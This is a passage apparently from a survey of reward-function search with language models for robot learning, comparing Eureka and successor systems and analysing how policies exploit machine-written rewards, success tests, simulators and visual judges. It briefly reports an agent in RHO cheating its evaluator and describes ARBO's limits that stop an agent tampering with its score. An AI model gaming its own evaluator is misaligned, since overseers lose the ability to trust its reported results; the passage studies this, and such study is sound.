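Familiarity with the tasks could also have helped GPT-4. Ma and colleagues argue that the benchmarks came out too close to GPT-4's training cutoff for it to know much about them. But they acknowledge that researchers had already used many of the Isaac Gym tasks widely, though in other code. The argument is more convincing for the two-handed tasks.

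Cardenoso and Caarls raise the more basic objection that Eureka cannot define good performance by itself and depends on a metric written by a person. The metric can also compensate for mistaken instructions. In one two-handed task, GPT-4 is given an official description about closing an open door, but the metric rewards an open one. A one-pass system would have only the description, while Eureka's search can use the scores to discover that the door should be open. Where no metric exists, as for running with a natural gait, Ma and colleagues let people comment on the robot's behaviour instead.

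The results show that GPT-4 can find rewards at least as good as most published benchmark rewards when it has several hundred training runs and a ready-made metric. This is useful, but narrower than a claim of human-level reward design. A fair test of that broader claim would give human experts the same number of training runs, or run an automatic search over the weights in their rewards.

### Re-runs with other models

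Gao and Zhang's team re-ran Eureka on seven of the Isaac Gym tasks with two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They allowed 80 reward samples per task, a fifth of the original total. The table gives their scores with GPT-4o, and the last column is calculated from the other three.

| Task | Sparse | Human | Eureka with GPT-4o | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant", running | 0.14 | 6.75 | 5.77 | 0.85 |
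| Four-legged ANYmal, following target speeds | −2.05 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| Humanoid, running | 3.01 | 5.89 | 5.44 | 0.84 |
| Quadcopter, hovering | −1.35 | −0.08 | −0.03 | 1.04 |
| Allegro hand, turning an object | 0.03 | 11.41 | 22.55 | 1.98 |
| Arm, opening a drawer | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 6.86 |
| Shadow Hand, turning an object | 0.04 | 8.56 | 12.27 | 1.44 |

Eureka's average score is 2.00, where 1.00 matches the human-written rewards. Without the drawer task, the average is 1.19, and the median task scores 1.04. The drawer score is so high mostly because the policy trained with the human reward opens the drawer only 11% of the time. Eureka did much better than the human rewards on the drawer and the two robot-hand tasks, about the same on ANYmal and the quadcopter, and slightly worse on the two running tasks, although the humanoid difference is within the noise.

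Eureka's results depended heavily on the choice of language model. With GPT-4o-mini, its average was 0.63, and its drawer reward did worse than the sparse one. On ten two-handed tasks, Gao and colleagues used only GPT-4o-mini but raised the limit to 512 samples. Eureka still reached less than half the success rate of the human rewards on tasks such as twisting off a bottle cap and stacking blocks. It did well on tasks like the kettle and the doors, where the human rewards had low success rates. Gao and colleagues were promoting a competing search method, so they had little reason to optimize Eureka's performance. Still, as in the original experiments, the largest gains came where the human reward was weak.

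Cardenoso and Caarls used a still smaller model, gpt-4.1-nano, with NVIDIA's own version of Eureka for a newer simulator. For each of five tasks, they ran ten searches with 40 candidates each, again 400 trainings. On all five tasks, the average search produced a worse reward than the human default. On the drawer task, even the best of the ten searches failed almost completely. A user who can run only one search should expect worse results than the published ones suggest, especially with a small model.

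Newer systems still report best cases. *MLREF* (2026), for example, keeps the best of three complete searches. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) uses Eureka's training settings unchanged, so its comparisons also rely on settings that were tuned for the human rewards.

*RDA* (2026) re-ran Eureka with GPT-5 and used it as the main baseline for a system that also analyses the robot's visible behaviour. A stronger language model can read Eureka's reflection more carefully, but the reflection still consists of numbers. In the drawer task, those numbers can show that the reaching term stopped improving, but not whether the gripper missed the handle or struck the cabinet door.

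## Reducing the number of training runs a reward search needs

Training policies uses most of the resources in a reward search. Li and colleagues timed candidate rewards on ten two-handed tasks. Training a policy with one candidate took from 23 minutes, for putting an object in a bucket, to 134 minutes, for the kettle task. The average was about an hour, so a search over 128 candidates needs roughly 128 hours of training per task, although several policies can train at once. By contrast, the language model cost 18 cents for the whole search when Gao and colleagues ran Eureka with GPT-4o-mini on a running task. Researchers therefore usually measure a search's budget by the number of candidates it trains.

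Li and colleagues describe every such search with two rules:

Rₜ₊₁ ~ g(T, φ(Dₜ))

Dₜ holds every reward tried so far and its score, and φ selects the part of this history that goes into the next prompt. g turns that selection and the task description T into a new reward, with some randomness from the language model. In Eureka, φ keeps only the previous round's best reward and its reflection, and g is a fixed request to improve that reward. Many later systems change φ, g or both, while others reduce the compute each test needs.

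### Keeping several rewards

A simple change is to keep more than one reward. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) maintains a population of rewards, in which high-scoring ones are more likely to become parents. The language model then modifies one parent (mutation) or combines two (crossover). In the version that Li and colleagues ran, the population holds at most 13 rewards and both operations are equally likely. The original system uses human ratings, but the comparisons in this section use an automatic version based on the task metric.

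*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the five best rewards and prompts the language model in three roles. The Explorer prompt shows the model two of the five and asks for a structurally different reward. The Guardian prompt shows it the best one and allows it to rescale, limit or smooth the terms, but not change the logic. The Evolver prompt asks it to combine two rewards. The first round generates 16 candidates without roles. In the next four rounds, 12, 8, 4 and 0 of the 16 candidates come from the Explorer prompt, and the other two roles split the rest.

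In one example, two robot hands had to lift a pot to a target position, and a reward function from the first round led to no successes. It gave 2 × exp(−10d), where d is the pot's distance from the target in metres, plus up to 0.5 for keeping the pot still, wherever it was. A pot resting half a metre from the target received 0.50 per step for stillness and only 0.01 for its position, so lifting it reduced the reward at first. The Explorer's version rewarded stillness only near the target, added a reward for upward movement, and replaced exp(−10d) with exp(−5d), which is 12 times as large at half a metre. The Guardian then capped the reward for upward movement and softened several other terms, and performance rose sharply.

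With 80 candidates per task, R²E beat Eureka, REvolve and Gao and colleagues' tree search on all 14 tasks. Its average human normalized score on six Isaac Gym tasks was 2.49, compared with 1.46 for Eureka. Most of that gap comes from the drawer task, and without it the averages fall to 1.36 and 1.13. A pool of five rewards did best in a test on four of the same tasks, so that pool size may suit these tasks particularly well.

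Chang and colleagues also varied the number of rounds and the number of candidates per round. Their results bear on whether more rounds or larger rounds are better, which the original Eureka experiments did not settle.

| Candidates | Arrangement | Ant, speed | Allegro hand, successes in a row | Two-handed pen task, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 round of 16 | 4.83 | 16.6 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 5 rounds of 4 | 6.08 | 19.1 | 0.60 |
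| 40 | 5 rounds of 8 | 6.57 | 20.9 | 0.75 |
| 48 | 3 rounds of 16 | 5.76 | 20.6 | 0.65 |
| 80 | 5 rounds of 16 | 7.26 | 23.4 | 0.90 |

Five rounds of 8 training runs did better than three rounds of 16 on all three tasks, with 40 runs in total instead of 48. On the ant, even five rounds of 4 did better than three rounds of 16. This suggests that feedback between rounds helps more than extra samples, at least for R²E. But more rounds can take longer, because each round has to wait for the previous one, whereas a lab with enough GPUs can train a whole round at once.

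### Searching a tree of rewards

RF-Agent, a system by Gao and colleagues, keeps every candidate reward in a tree, each below the one it came from. The tree therefore records the edits that led to good rewards, which a population does not. RF-Agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play board games. It follows the most promising branch down to a reward, and the language model writes eight new ones below it. Two change the terms of the parent, two change its weights, and two combine it with high-scoring rewards from elsewhere in the tree. One draws on the chain of edits above the parent, and one deliberately takes a different approach.

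RF-Agent chooses branches by their value plus a bonus for those it has rarely visited. After each expansion, it sets the value of a reward to 0.3 times the old value plus 0.7 times the best value among its children. If a reward scores 0.2 and its best child scores 0.8, its value rises to 0.62, so the search can return to a weak reward that was a good starting point. The bonus shrinks during the search, which shifts effort from rarely visited branches to those with the highest values. Since early rewards for hard tasks often all score near zero, the language model also estimates how well each reward matches the way an expert would do the task.

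With GPT-4o and 80 candidates, RF-Agent's average normalized score on the Isaac Gym tasks, excluding the drawer task, was 1.34, compared with 1.19 for Eureka. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent scored 1.25 and Eureka 0.83, so the tree helped the weaker model much more. Gao and colleagues also invented two tasks for the ant robot that were unlikely to appear in a language model's training data. Robots trained with RF-Agent's reward ran to a checkpoint and back 82% of the time, compared with 52% for Eureka's, and succeeded at lying on their backs 73% of the time, compared with 64%.

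Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RF-Agent still needs repeated training, although it gets better results from a given number of training runs. On four graphics cards, a search took nine hours on average for an Isaac Gym task and 40 hours for a two-handed task, for which they allowed 512 candidate reward functions.

### Tuning weights and reusing earlier work

Language models are better at choosing reward terms than at choosing their weights, so some systems set the weights separately. R*, published by Pengyi Li and colleagues in 2025, alternates between revising the terms and adjusting the weights. The language model first adds, removes or improves terms, or combines parts of two rewards. Several language-model critics then compare recorded attempts, and R* adjusts the weights until the reward matches their comparisons.

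The adjustment uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring attempt A to attempt B is 1/(1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))), where R is the total reward for an attempt. Suppose the critics prefer an attempt that half opens a drawer to one that only reaches the handle, but the reward gives the first attempt 3 points and the second 5. The model then gives the critics' choice a probability of 12%. Raising the weight on the drawer's position increases that probability, and R* can test many such changes without training a policy for each one. But a reward that ranks finished attempts correctly may still be hard to learn from.

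Zeng, Mu and Shao had proposed a similar method in 2024, in *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*. The language model picks the terms of the reward function and ranks the robot's attempts, and the system adjusts the terms' weights until the reward function ranks the attempts the same way. *MLREF* instead saves work by reusing modules of reward code.

A search can also reuse policies. ROSKA, which Huang, Chang and colleagues published in 2025, starts new policies from a mixture of the best earlier policy and random parameters. If an arm can already grip a drawer handle, the next reward only has to get it to pull. But the score of a reward depends on earlier policies, and the final reward may not work for a policy trained from scratch. This makes the reward harder to reuse, though it matters little to someone who only needs the trained policy.

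### Cheap tests before full training

In *EvoNav*, Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026) try to improve rewards as far as possible before training full policies. Their robot must cross a square 12 metres wide among up to 20 moving people. The search works on eight rewards at a time and has three stages.

| Stage | Test | Rewards tested | Training steps in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rank recorded paths | 8 in each of 10 generations | None |
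| 2 | Train a small policy for 8,000 steps | 8 in each of 16 rounds | About 1 million |
| 3 | Train a full policy for 10 million steps | 8 in each of 3 rounds | 240 million |

In the first stage, a fixed rule ranks ten recorded paths through each of 100 scenes, placing success above progress and progress above collision. A reward gets a high score if it ranks the paths in a similar order. This takes minutes on an ordinary processor and can catch serious mistakes. The published starting reward contains such a mistake. Its progress term measures distance from the start instead of distance to the goal, so a robot could earn reward by moving away from the start in any direction.

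The 128 short trainings in the second stage together use about a tenth as many steps as one full training, yet the first two stages produced nearly all of the improvement. In crowds with randomized behaviour, the success rate was 90.1% after the first stage, 92.9% after the second and 93.2% after the third. A human-written reward reached 89.4% and Eureka 86.7%. The 24 full trainings in the third stage mainly reduced collisions, from 5.9% to 4.5%, while timeouts rose from 1.4% to 2.3%. The whole search took 9.2 hours of processor time, compared with 36 hours for CARD, another reward search that uses a language model. Zhao and colleagues do not report Eureka's processor time.

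The method only works if rewards that do well in the short training runs also do well in full training. Zhao and colleagues say they measured this with rank correlations, but they publish only the distribution of scores at each stage. The distributions look alike, but two stages with the same distribution can still rank the rewards differently. The method also may not transfer to manipulation. An arm learning to open a drawer may never touch the handle in a thousandth of the usual training time, in which case good and bad rewards would score about the same.

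### An agent that reads the whole record

Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent and R* use fixed rules to choose what goes into the language model's prompt. Li and colleagues found that in tree searches on seven two-handed tasks, 77% of 684 candidates neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in a later prompt. This figure somewhat overstates the waste, because few candidates in any search set a new record, and a tree search still uses low scores to decide where to search next. But the search made no further use of those candidates' code, training curves and error messages, which may show why a reward failed.

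Their own system, ARBO, leaves the choice to an agent, a language model that can run commands and read and write files over many steps. The agent works in a folder that contains:

- the task's code, which it can read but not change
- a log of every candidate, with its score, the value of each reward term during training, and the error trace if it crashed
- the agent's own notes, which it rewrites every round with its diagnosis and a hypothesis for each new candidate
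- all earlier rewards, with a record of which one each came from

In a typical round, the agent reads the scores, inspects the training curves of the best reward, checks why another candidate crashed, and writes a new batch of candidates. A separate program trains and scores the batch, then adds the results to the log. The agent can read the task metric's code, but it cannot edit the metric, run the evaluation or alter the log. These limits stop the agent from tampering with its score, but they do not fix gaps in the metric.

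Under one rule that the agent does not control, the program prompts it to try new structures for the first five rounds and to refine the best reward after that. If 20 rounds in a row bring no improvement, the program prompts the agent to try new structures again for up to five rounds.

With 128 candidates per task, ARBO reached an average success rate of 91.8% on ten two-handed tasks. Li and colleagues report a relative gain of 29.9% over the average of five competing searches, which was 70.7%. The relative gain over the best of the five, Eureka at 79.2%, is 16%. Two tasks, placing an object in a bucket and stacking blocks, account for more than half of the lead over Eureka. After 64 candidates, ARBO had already passed every competitor's final score. All methods searched with a single training seed, and the results are the best scores seen, so they are probably all somewhat too high.

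ARBO's advantage was largest where feedback was rare. In a power-grid simulation that gives a score only after a blackout or four weeks of operation, ARBO did far better than the other methods. In a traffic-signal simulation that reports delays at every step, all methods ended with similar performance.

ARBO's agent reads about 177,000 tokens (word fragments) per candidate, compared with 3,900 for Eureka's fixed prompt, and writes about six times as many tokens as Eureka does. At the token prices that Gao and colleagues quote, the language model would cost about $20 per task with ARBO and $1.40 with Eureka. If each candidate takes an hour on one graphics processor, which Zhao and colleagues price at 50 cents, the difference would pay for about 38 more Eureka candidates. ARBO saves more than that, about 64 candidates, but comparing only the number of candidates would overstate its savings.

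Li and colleagues then removed parts of ARBO to see which mattered, using one task from each of four domains. The manipulation task was placing an object in a bucket, where ARBO had its largest lead over Eureka, so the losses may be smaller on other manipulation tasks. Seven reduced versions lost an average of 35% of the gain on that task and 58% on the power grid. On every task, removing the log did more harm than removing the notes. An ordinary coding agent with the same language model, but without ARBO's log format and schedule, matched the full system on traffic signals and lost most of the gain on the power grid.

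ARBO also needs a capable language model. Of the five that Li and colleagues tried, MiniMax-Text-01, which does not reason step by step before answering, produced almost no gain. On most tasks it used up its budget without finding a reward that beat the reference. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model run locally, also did poorly, especially on manipulation.

### Which comparisons are fair

| System | Source | Full trainings per task | Tasks | Language model | Result, with Eureka's in the same test |
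|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-Agent | Gao and colleagues | 80 or 512 | 7 Isaac Gym, 10 two-handed | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | Normalized score 1.34, Eureka 1.19 (GPT-4o, without the drawer) |
| R²E | Chang and colleagues | 80 | 6 Isaac Gym, 8 two-handed | Qwen3-Max | Normalized score 1.36, Eureka 1.13 (without the drawer) |
| EvoNav | Zhao and colleagues | 24, plus cheap tests | Crowd navigation | gpt-oss-120B | Success 93.2%, Eureka 86.7% |
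| ARBO | Li and colleagues | 128, or 72 for walking | 10 two-handed, 4 walking, 4 traffic, 1 power grid | MiniMax-M2.7 | Success 91.8%, Eureka 79.2% (two-handed tasks) |

In the RF-Agent, R²E and ARBO comparisons, all methods had the same language model, number of candidates and training settings. Zhao and colleagues used the same policy design and training procedure for every reward search, but they do not say how many candidates Eureka had. In all four comparisons, the team proposing the new method re-ran Eureka itself. Li and colleagues had to write their own version of R* because no official code exists, so its average of 64.0%, the lowest of the five competitors, is weak evidence against it. None of the four teams reports how much results vary when the whole search is repeated.

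Scores from different papers are not comparable. With 80 candidates on the task of turning an object with a Shadow Hand, Eureka scored 12.27 in Gao and colleagues' re-run, above the human-written reward, but 4.93 in Chang and colleagues' re-run, below the human-written reward.

Even the ranking of methods can change between studies. Gao and colleagues and Li and colleagues both compared RF-Agent with Eureka on the same ten two-handed tasks. RF-Agent clearly beat Eureka in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but averaged 70.7% to Eureka's 79.2% in Li and colleagues'. Both teams ran Eureka for 32 rounds, one with 16 candidates per round and the other with 4. The most obvious remaining difference is the language model, since Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for these tasks and Li and colleagues used MiniMax-M2.7, a newer reasoning model. RF-Agent's lead on the Isaac Gym tasks also shrank when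 Gao and colleagues switched to the stronger GPT-4o. Elaborate search rules may therefore mainly compensate for a language model that is poor at revising rewards. If so, a team with a strong model could get much of the same benefit by running plain Eureka in many small rounds.

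## How policies exploit machine-written rewards and success tests

Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that scores well on a reward or success test as written, even if the code's author wanted something else. Scoring well without doing what was meant is called specification gaming, or reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine learning, describes it as satisfying the letter of a task while violating its spirit.

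*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a written reward as hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Suppose cleaning the kitchen is worth 3 and cleaning each of two small rooms is worth 1, but the written reward gives a robot 1 per room. The robot then gets 2 for cleaning both small rooms and only 1 for cleaning the kitchen, which is worth more. Because one such pair is enough, many rough rewards are hackable, but training may never find the policy that exploits them.

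In robot training, the gap can be in four places:

- The reward pays for the wrong thing.
- The success test passes behaviour that does not achieve the task.
- The simulator's physics contain an error that a policy can use.
- An agent that designs rewards or robot programs games its own evaluator.

### Hovering near the handle

Suppose a language model writes a drawer reward that gives 0.1 for every step the hand is near the handle, plus 5 for opening the drawer, which ends the attempt. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, hovering near the handle forever has a total discounted reward of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Opening the drawer gives only 5 and ends the hovering reward, so the best policy never opens it. With a time limit, hovering still earns more than opening the drawer immediately if at least 69 steps remain. At γ = 0.8, endless hovering earns only 0.5, so the best policy opens the drawer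 as soon as it can.

Two changes to the bonus remove the problem. The table compares a policy that hovers forever with one that opens the drawer 20 steps after the hand arrives, using a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

| Bonus for being near the handle | Hover forever | Open the drawer after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at every step | 10.00 | 5.91 |
| 0.1 once, on arrival | 0.10 | 4.19 |
| Potential-based, with Φ = 0.1 near the handle and 0 elsewhere | 0.00 | 4.09 |

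To give the bonus only once, the code has to record that it has already given it. In the potential-based version, arriving adds 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 to the reward, and each step of hovering then subtracts 0.001. Over an endless hover, the discounted penalties exactly cancel the arrival bonus. Opening the drawer is worth 4.09, the same as with no bonus.

*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), a case study with a mobile robot, describes agents that "farm" intermediate rewards rather than finish the task. It also describes the opposite error, in which an agent forces the episode to end early to collect the final reward. The prompt in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (2025) instructs GPT-4 to reward a decrease in distance to the object, which discourages hovering near it. But the prompt also recommends rewarding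 contact between the fingers and the object, and if the code rewards contact at every step, the policy can collect more reward by holding on than by finishing. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that each added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit.

Some machine-written rewards for robots have this flaw, including the reward for stillness in Chang and colleagues' pot-lifting task. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes another, which a language model wrote for a simulated walker with a target speed of 1 m/s. The reward is a weighted sum of sensible quantities (forward speed, upright posture and torso height). A motionless walker gets almost nothing from the speed term, which has a tolerance of only 0.25 m/s, but it can earn the full reward from the posture terms. Early in training, the reward therefore guides the walker toward standing still. It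 also penalizes walking faster than 1 m/s, which the task allows.

### Reward flooding and misread interfaces

Wang and colleagues studied how machine-written rewards fail and whether automatic warnings can help a language model repair them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote the rewards for most of their experiments. The main tests used MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds in which an agent chooses among seven actions, such as turning, moving forward and picking something up.

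Two kinds of mistake kept recurring. The first was reward flooding, in which a bonus given at every step outweighs the reward for finishing. One reward for the 8×8 key-and-door task gave 0.02 for each forward step, so the agent walked in circles, collecting a high reward but succeeding in only about 5% of attempts. The second was misreading the interface, as when Haiku confused the numbers that stand for actions or used information that the environment does not provide. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent.

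The repair process starts with a trial run of 500 attempts. A program then applies fixed rules to the results and sends any warnings to Haiku, along with the old code, the success rate and the mean reward.

| Warning | Condition |
|---|---|
| Possible reward hacking | Mean reward above 0.5 and success rate below 20% |
| Bonuses too weak | Mean reward below 0.1 and success rate below 10% |
| Learning has stalled | Success rate between 10% and 70%, with less than 5 points of improvement after more than 1,000 attempts |

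The last rule cannot apply in a trial run of 500 attempts. Haiku revises the reward until the success rate reaches 95%, up to three times, and the agent then trains for 3,000 attempts. Every revision prompt also contains general advice, including a warning against bonuses at every step. *DrEureka* (2024), a successor to Eureka, keeps its related rule about rescaling oversized terms.

In one run on the 8×8 grid, Haiku's first reward gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for each step holding the key, so holding the key for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. The success rate in the trial run was 29%. It rose to 67% after Haiku replaced the holding bonus with one for getting further across the grid, and then to 78%. The final reward also dropped the progress bonuses and penalized standing still for too long. The fully trained agent reached 99%.

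The averages over ten runs show large gains on some tasks and losses on others.

| Task | No added reward | One pass | With revisions | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 8×8 (DoorKey) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Key in a corridor (KeyCorridor) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Key, door and box (UnlockPickup) | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| Path past lava (LavaGap) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
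| Four rooms (FourRooms) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Extra training does not explain the gains on the first two tasks. When Wang and colleagues gave the one-pass rewards as many attempts as the revised ones used in total, success was 57.9% on DoorKey and 54.8% on KeyCorridor.

### How much the warnings contribute

Other controls weaken the claim that the improvement comes from diagnosing a reward's mistakes. When Haiku received only the success rate and mean reward, without warnings or advice, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Restoring the general advice, but not the specific warnings, raised success to 87.6% and 70.7%. The remaining gaps to the full method are within statistical noise. Much of the benefit therefore comes from advice that someone could write before seeing any results.

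In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave the one-pass prompt the same advice and a complete description of the interface, and ran three language models on both tasks. Revision changed the average success rate by −5.6 to +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro already reached 99.5% on DoorKey in one pass. With the complete description, none of the accepted reward functions reflected a misreading of the interface, so such errors seem to come largely from poor documentation.

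Searching without a diagnosis also worked well. A small Eureka-style search averaged 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for revision with warnings. Both methods used the same number of model calls and training attempts, and neither difference was significant.

The reward hacking rule may itself do harm. In a test with only three runs per task, removing it raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100% and left DoorKey about the same. Wang and colleagues suspect that false alarms prompt Haiku to change rewards that were working. But KeyCorridor results are erratic. A five-run repeat of the full method averaged 55.2%, compared with 86.7% originally.

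The rule fails on simulated running and hopping robots because these tasks have no success test. The program recorded a success rate of zero even when the mean reward reached about 2,000, so it warned of reward hacking in every round, and Haiku removed useful reward terms. The hopper's final score was 525, compared with 882 for the benchmark's standard reward with the same number of attempts. Rules based on whether the score was rising or falling stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve performance.

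Wang and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with sparse rewards and clear intermediate steps. Their main evidence comes from grid worlds, where "picked up the key" is a clear event. When a seven-jointed robot arm had to reach a point, revision raised success from 6.5% to only 12.8%. Reward flooding can affect robots too, but these experiments do not show how often.

### Success tests that pass the wrong behaviour

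Success tests can also have gaps. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the success tests of 142 tasks in three robot manipulation benchmarks. People had written these tests and mostly checked them against demonstrations by a scripted expert. A demonstration confirms that a test accepts one correct attempt, but not that it rejects wrong ones.

The audit used a language model agent to look for such gaps. The agent first wrote down what the instruction required and what the code accepted, then proposed situations where the two would differ. It built each situation in the simulator and ran the original test. A separate vision-language model, given images but not the code, judged whether the robot had done the task. Of 568 proposed situations, 183 produced the predicted verdict, and about two-thirds of those failed the visual check. After removing duplicates,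 Song and colleagues counted 61 defects in 49 tasks, and two human annotators confirmed all of them.

| Cause | Defects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 17 | The robot lifts a bottle but never shakes it, and passes |
| Indirect signal | 16 | The test reads the command to open the gripper, so a mouse still in the gripper counts as placed |
| Unstated requirement | 15 | A stapler on its mat fails because it is turned by 5° |
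| Loose geometry | 10 | A straw lying across the rim counts as inside the cup |
| Verdict too early | 3 | A stack of blocks passes while it is falling over |

Of the 61 defects, 40 let a wrong attempt pass and 21 rejected a correct one. The drawer test from the first section may have the last problem in the table. If it checks only whether the drawer's position exceeds 0.39 at one instant, it will pass a drawer that bounces open and then shut. Song and colleagues' repaired tests require the conditions to hold for one second.

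Song and colleagues also re-scored attempts by published policies. On the first two benchmarks, between 3% and 13% of each affected policy's recorded successes were false. The errors were concentrated in a few tasks. In the bell-clicking task, one policy's success rate fell from 95% to 20% and another's fell to zero, because the gripper had stopped above the bell without touching it. A third policy kept all of its successes. The researchers did not train any policies against the faulty tests, so these results show only the false successes that a loose test accepts without such training.

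*SEES* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Sol to write success tests as code. These tests serve as the sparse reward and determine when an attempt ends. They agreed with the official tests on 95.9% of 900 attempts, and on every attempt for 13 of the 18 tasks. The roughly 37 disagreements were all in the other five tasks, about 15% of the attempts at those tasks.

This is good agreement, but the official tests belong to RoboCasa365, one of the benchmarks that Song and colleagues audited. They found 18 defects in it, 17 of which let wrong attempts pass, so a generated test could match an official one and still be wrong. The 900 attempts also came from an existing policy that had not trained on the generated tests. A policy that trains on a test can end up in unusual situations where the test gives the wrong result.

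A false pass can also affect what a robot learns next. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) generates a succession of new tasks and uses a machine-written success test to determine whether each task enters the archive as learned. If the test for "run forward" checked only whether the robot had passed a certain point, a robot that tumbled past that point would also succeed. This example is hypothetical, as there seems to be no published case of a robot policy learning to exploit a success test written by a language model.

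### Errors in the simulated physics

Even with a sound reward and success test, a policy can succeed by doing something physically impossible that the simulator allows. *Midas* (2022) describes robots trained to insert a peg into a hole. In many of the successful attempts in Bullet, a widely used simulator, the peg passed through the wall of the container. Policies trained in Midas, a simulator that prevents objects from overlapping, did not do this. The example comes from Midas's developers, who were promoting their own simulator, but it shows how a test of the peg's final position can miss an impossible route.

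Contact errors can also create sudden motion. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) reports a can whose speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second while the robot was not touching it. The can flew away and the benchmark recorded a failure. In a task that rewards moving an object far or fast, the same error could count as a success.

Some simulators are neural networks trained on recordings of a robot, and they can be wrong about kinds of events that the recordings don't include. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), the recordings of a four-legged robot contained no falls. The simulators trained on them predicted falls in at most 0.2% of the policies' attempts, but the same policies fell in all 80 attempts in a physics simulator. Training had led the policies to movements far outside the recordings, where the learned simulators wrongly predicted that the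 robot would stay upright.

None of these cases involves a machine-written reward, and there seems to be no published robot example that does. The closest case is *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026), in which a search guided by a language model produced solar structures with very high scores. Some had tiers floating in the air, and others exploited the limited resolution of the optics simulator. The researchers had to inspect the designs, fix the scoring code or simulator, and run the search again. A reward search for robots also relies on a simulator, so it could have the same problem.

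### Why a search misses gaming of its own metric

A search like Eureka protects well against rewards that encourage the wrong behavior. If a candidate reward makes the arm hover instead of opening the drawer, the task metric stays near zero and the search drops that candidate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly recommends logging the real task metric separately from the reward during ordinary training.

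But this protection depends on the metric being right. Suppose one reward trains an arm to pull the drawer open by its handle, with a success rate of 80%. Another trains it to strike the cabinet so that the drawer briefly slides past 0.39, with a success rate of 95%. The search keeps the second reward and prompts the language model to improve it. Wang and colleagues' reward hacking rule would also miss this case, because it flags high reward with low success, and here the recorded success is high.

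A larger search is more likely to select a policy that games the metric. If 2% of candidates lead to a policy that games the metric and scores best, the chance of finding at least one among 80 candidates is 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80%. With 400 candidates, it is almost certain. A reward search usually works on one task at a time, so it matters little that a benchmark's tests are mostly accurate on average. On the bell-clicking task, for example, the search may select for a gripper that never touches the bell.

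A metric can also leave out part of what people want. One that measures only speed would accept an unstable run if it were fast enough, and Ma and colleagues describe "running in a stable gait" as hard to specify mathematically. The evaluator also needs protection if a coding agent can reach it. In *RHO*, Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) report that an agent writing robot control programs cheated in early attempts, so they isolated the agent from the evaluator.

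Some newer systems judge the robot from images, which can catch behaviour that a numerical metric misses, but a policy can exploit a visual judge too. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores images of an attempt against the instruction. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but it also raised the rate of failures in which the arm opened the upper drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's record of the middle drawer, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, which is within the noise.

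The success rate and the wrong-drawer rate can rise together because most of the original failures made little progress and scored poorly, while opening either drawer scored much better. If training doubles the odds of opening each drawer relative to those low-scoring failures, success rises from 17% to 26% and wrong-drawer failures rise from 14% to 21%. Someone watching only the success rate would see the improvement but miss the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

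The effect also appeared on a real arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of attempts after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the simulator's record. Using Robometer to decide when the task is finished would not help, because at the threshold its developers use, it classified 89% of wrong-drawer failures as successes but only 73% of true successes. Luo and colleagues fixed most of the problem by re-rendering the images with every object not named in the instruction returned to its starting position. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward, and training raised success by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9.

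## Adding visual and human judgement to reward search

When a reward search uses only numbers, a robot that throws a package to its target can score as well as one that pushes it there. This happened when Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, ran Eureka on a simulated humanoid. The robot was told to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it steadily to a target. But the success test measures only the horizontal distance between package and target, and the attempt ends once it falls below 10 cm, so a package in mid-air can pass. The package is also easy to throw because, although it is 80 cm wide, the published code gives it a mass of only about 2.6 kg.

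A stricter success test could rule out throwing, but whoever writes it would have to anticipate throwing, kicking and every other shortcut. Alternatively, a person or a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images or video) can watch the trained robot and describe what it does wrong.

### How the Reward Design Agent works

Lee and colleagues at Meta built the Reward Design Agent (RDA), which needs a written instruction, the environment's code and a picture of the scene. OpenAI's GPT-5 writes the reward functions and visually evaluates the results.

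1. GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks, about five for a simple task and ten for a long one.
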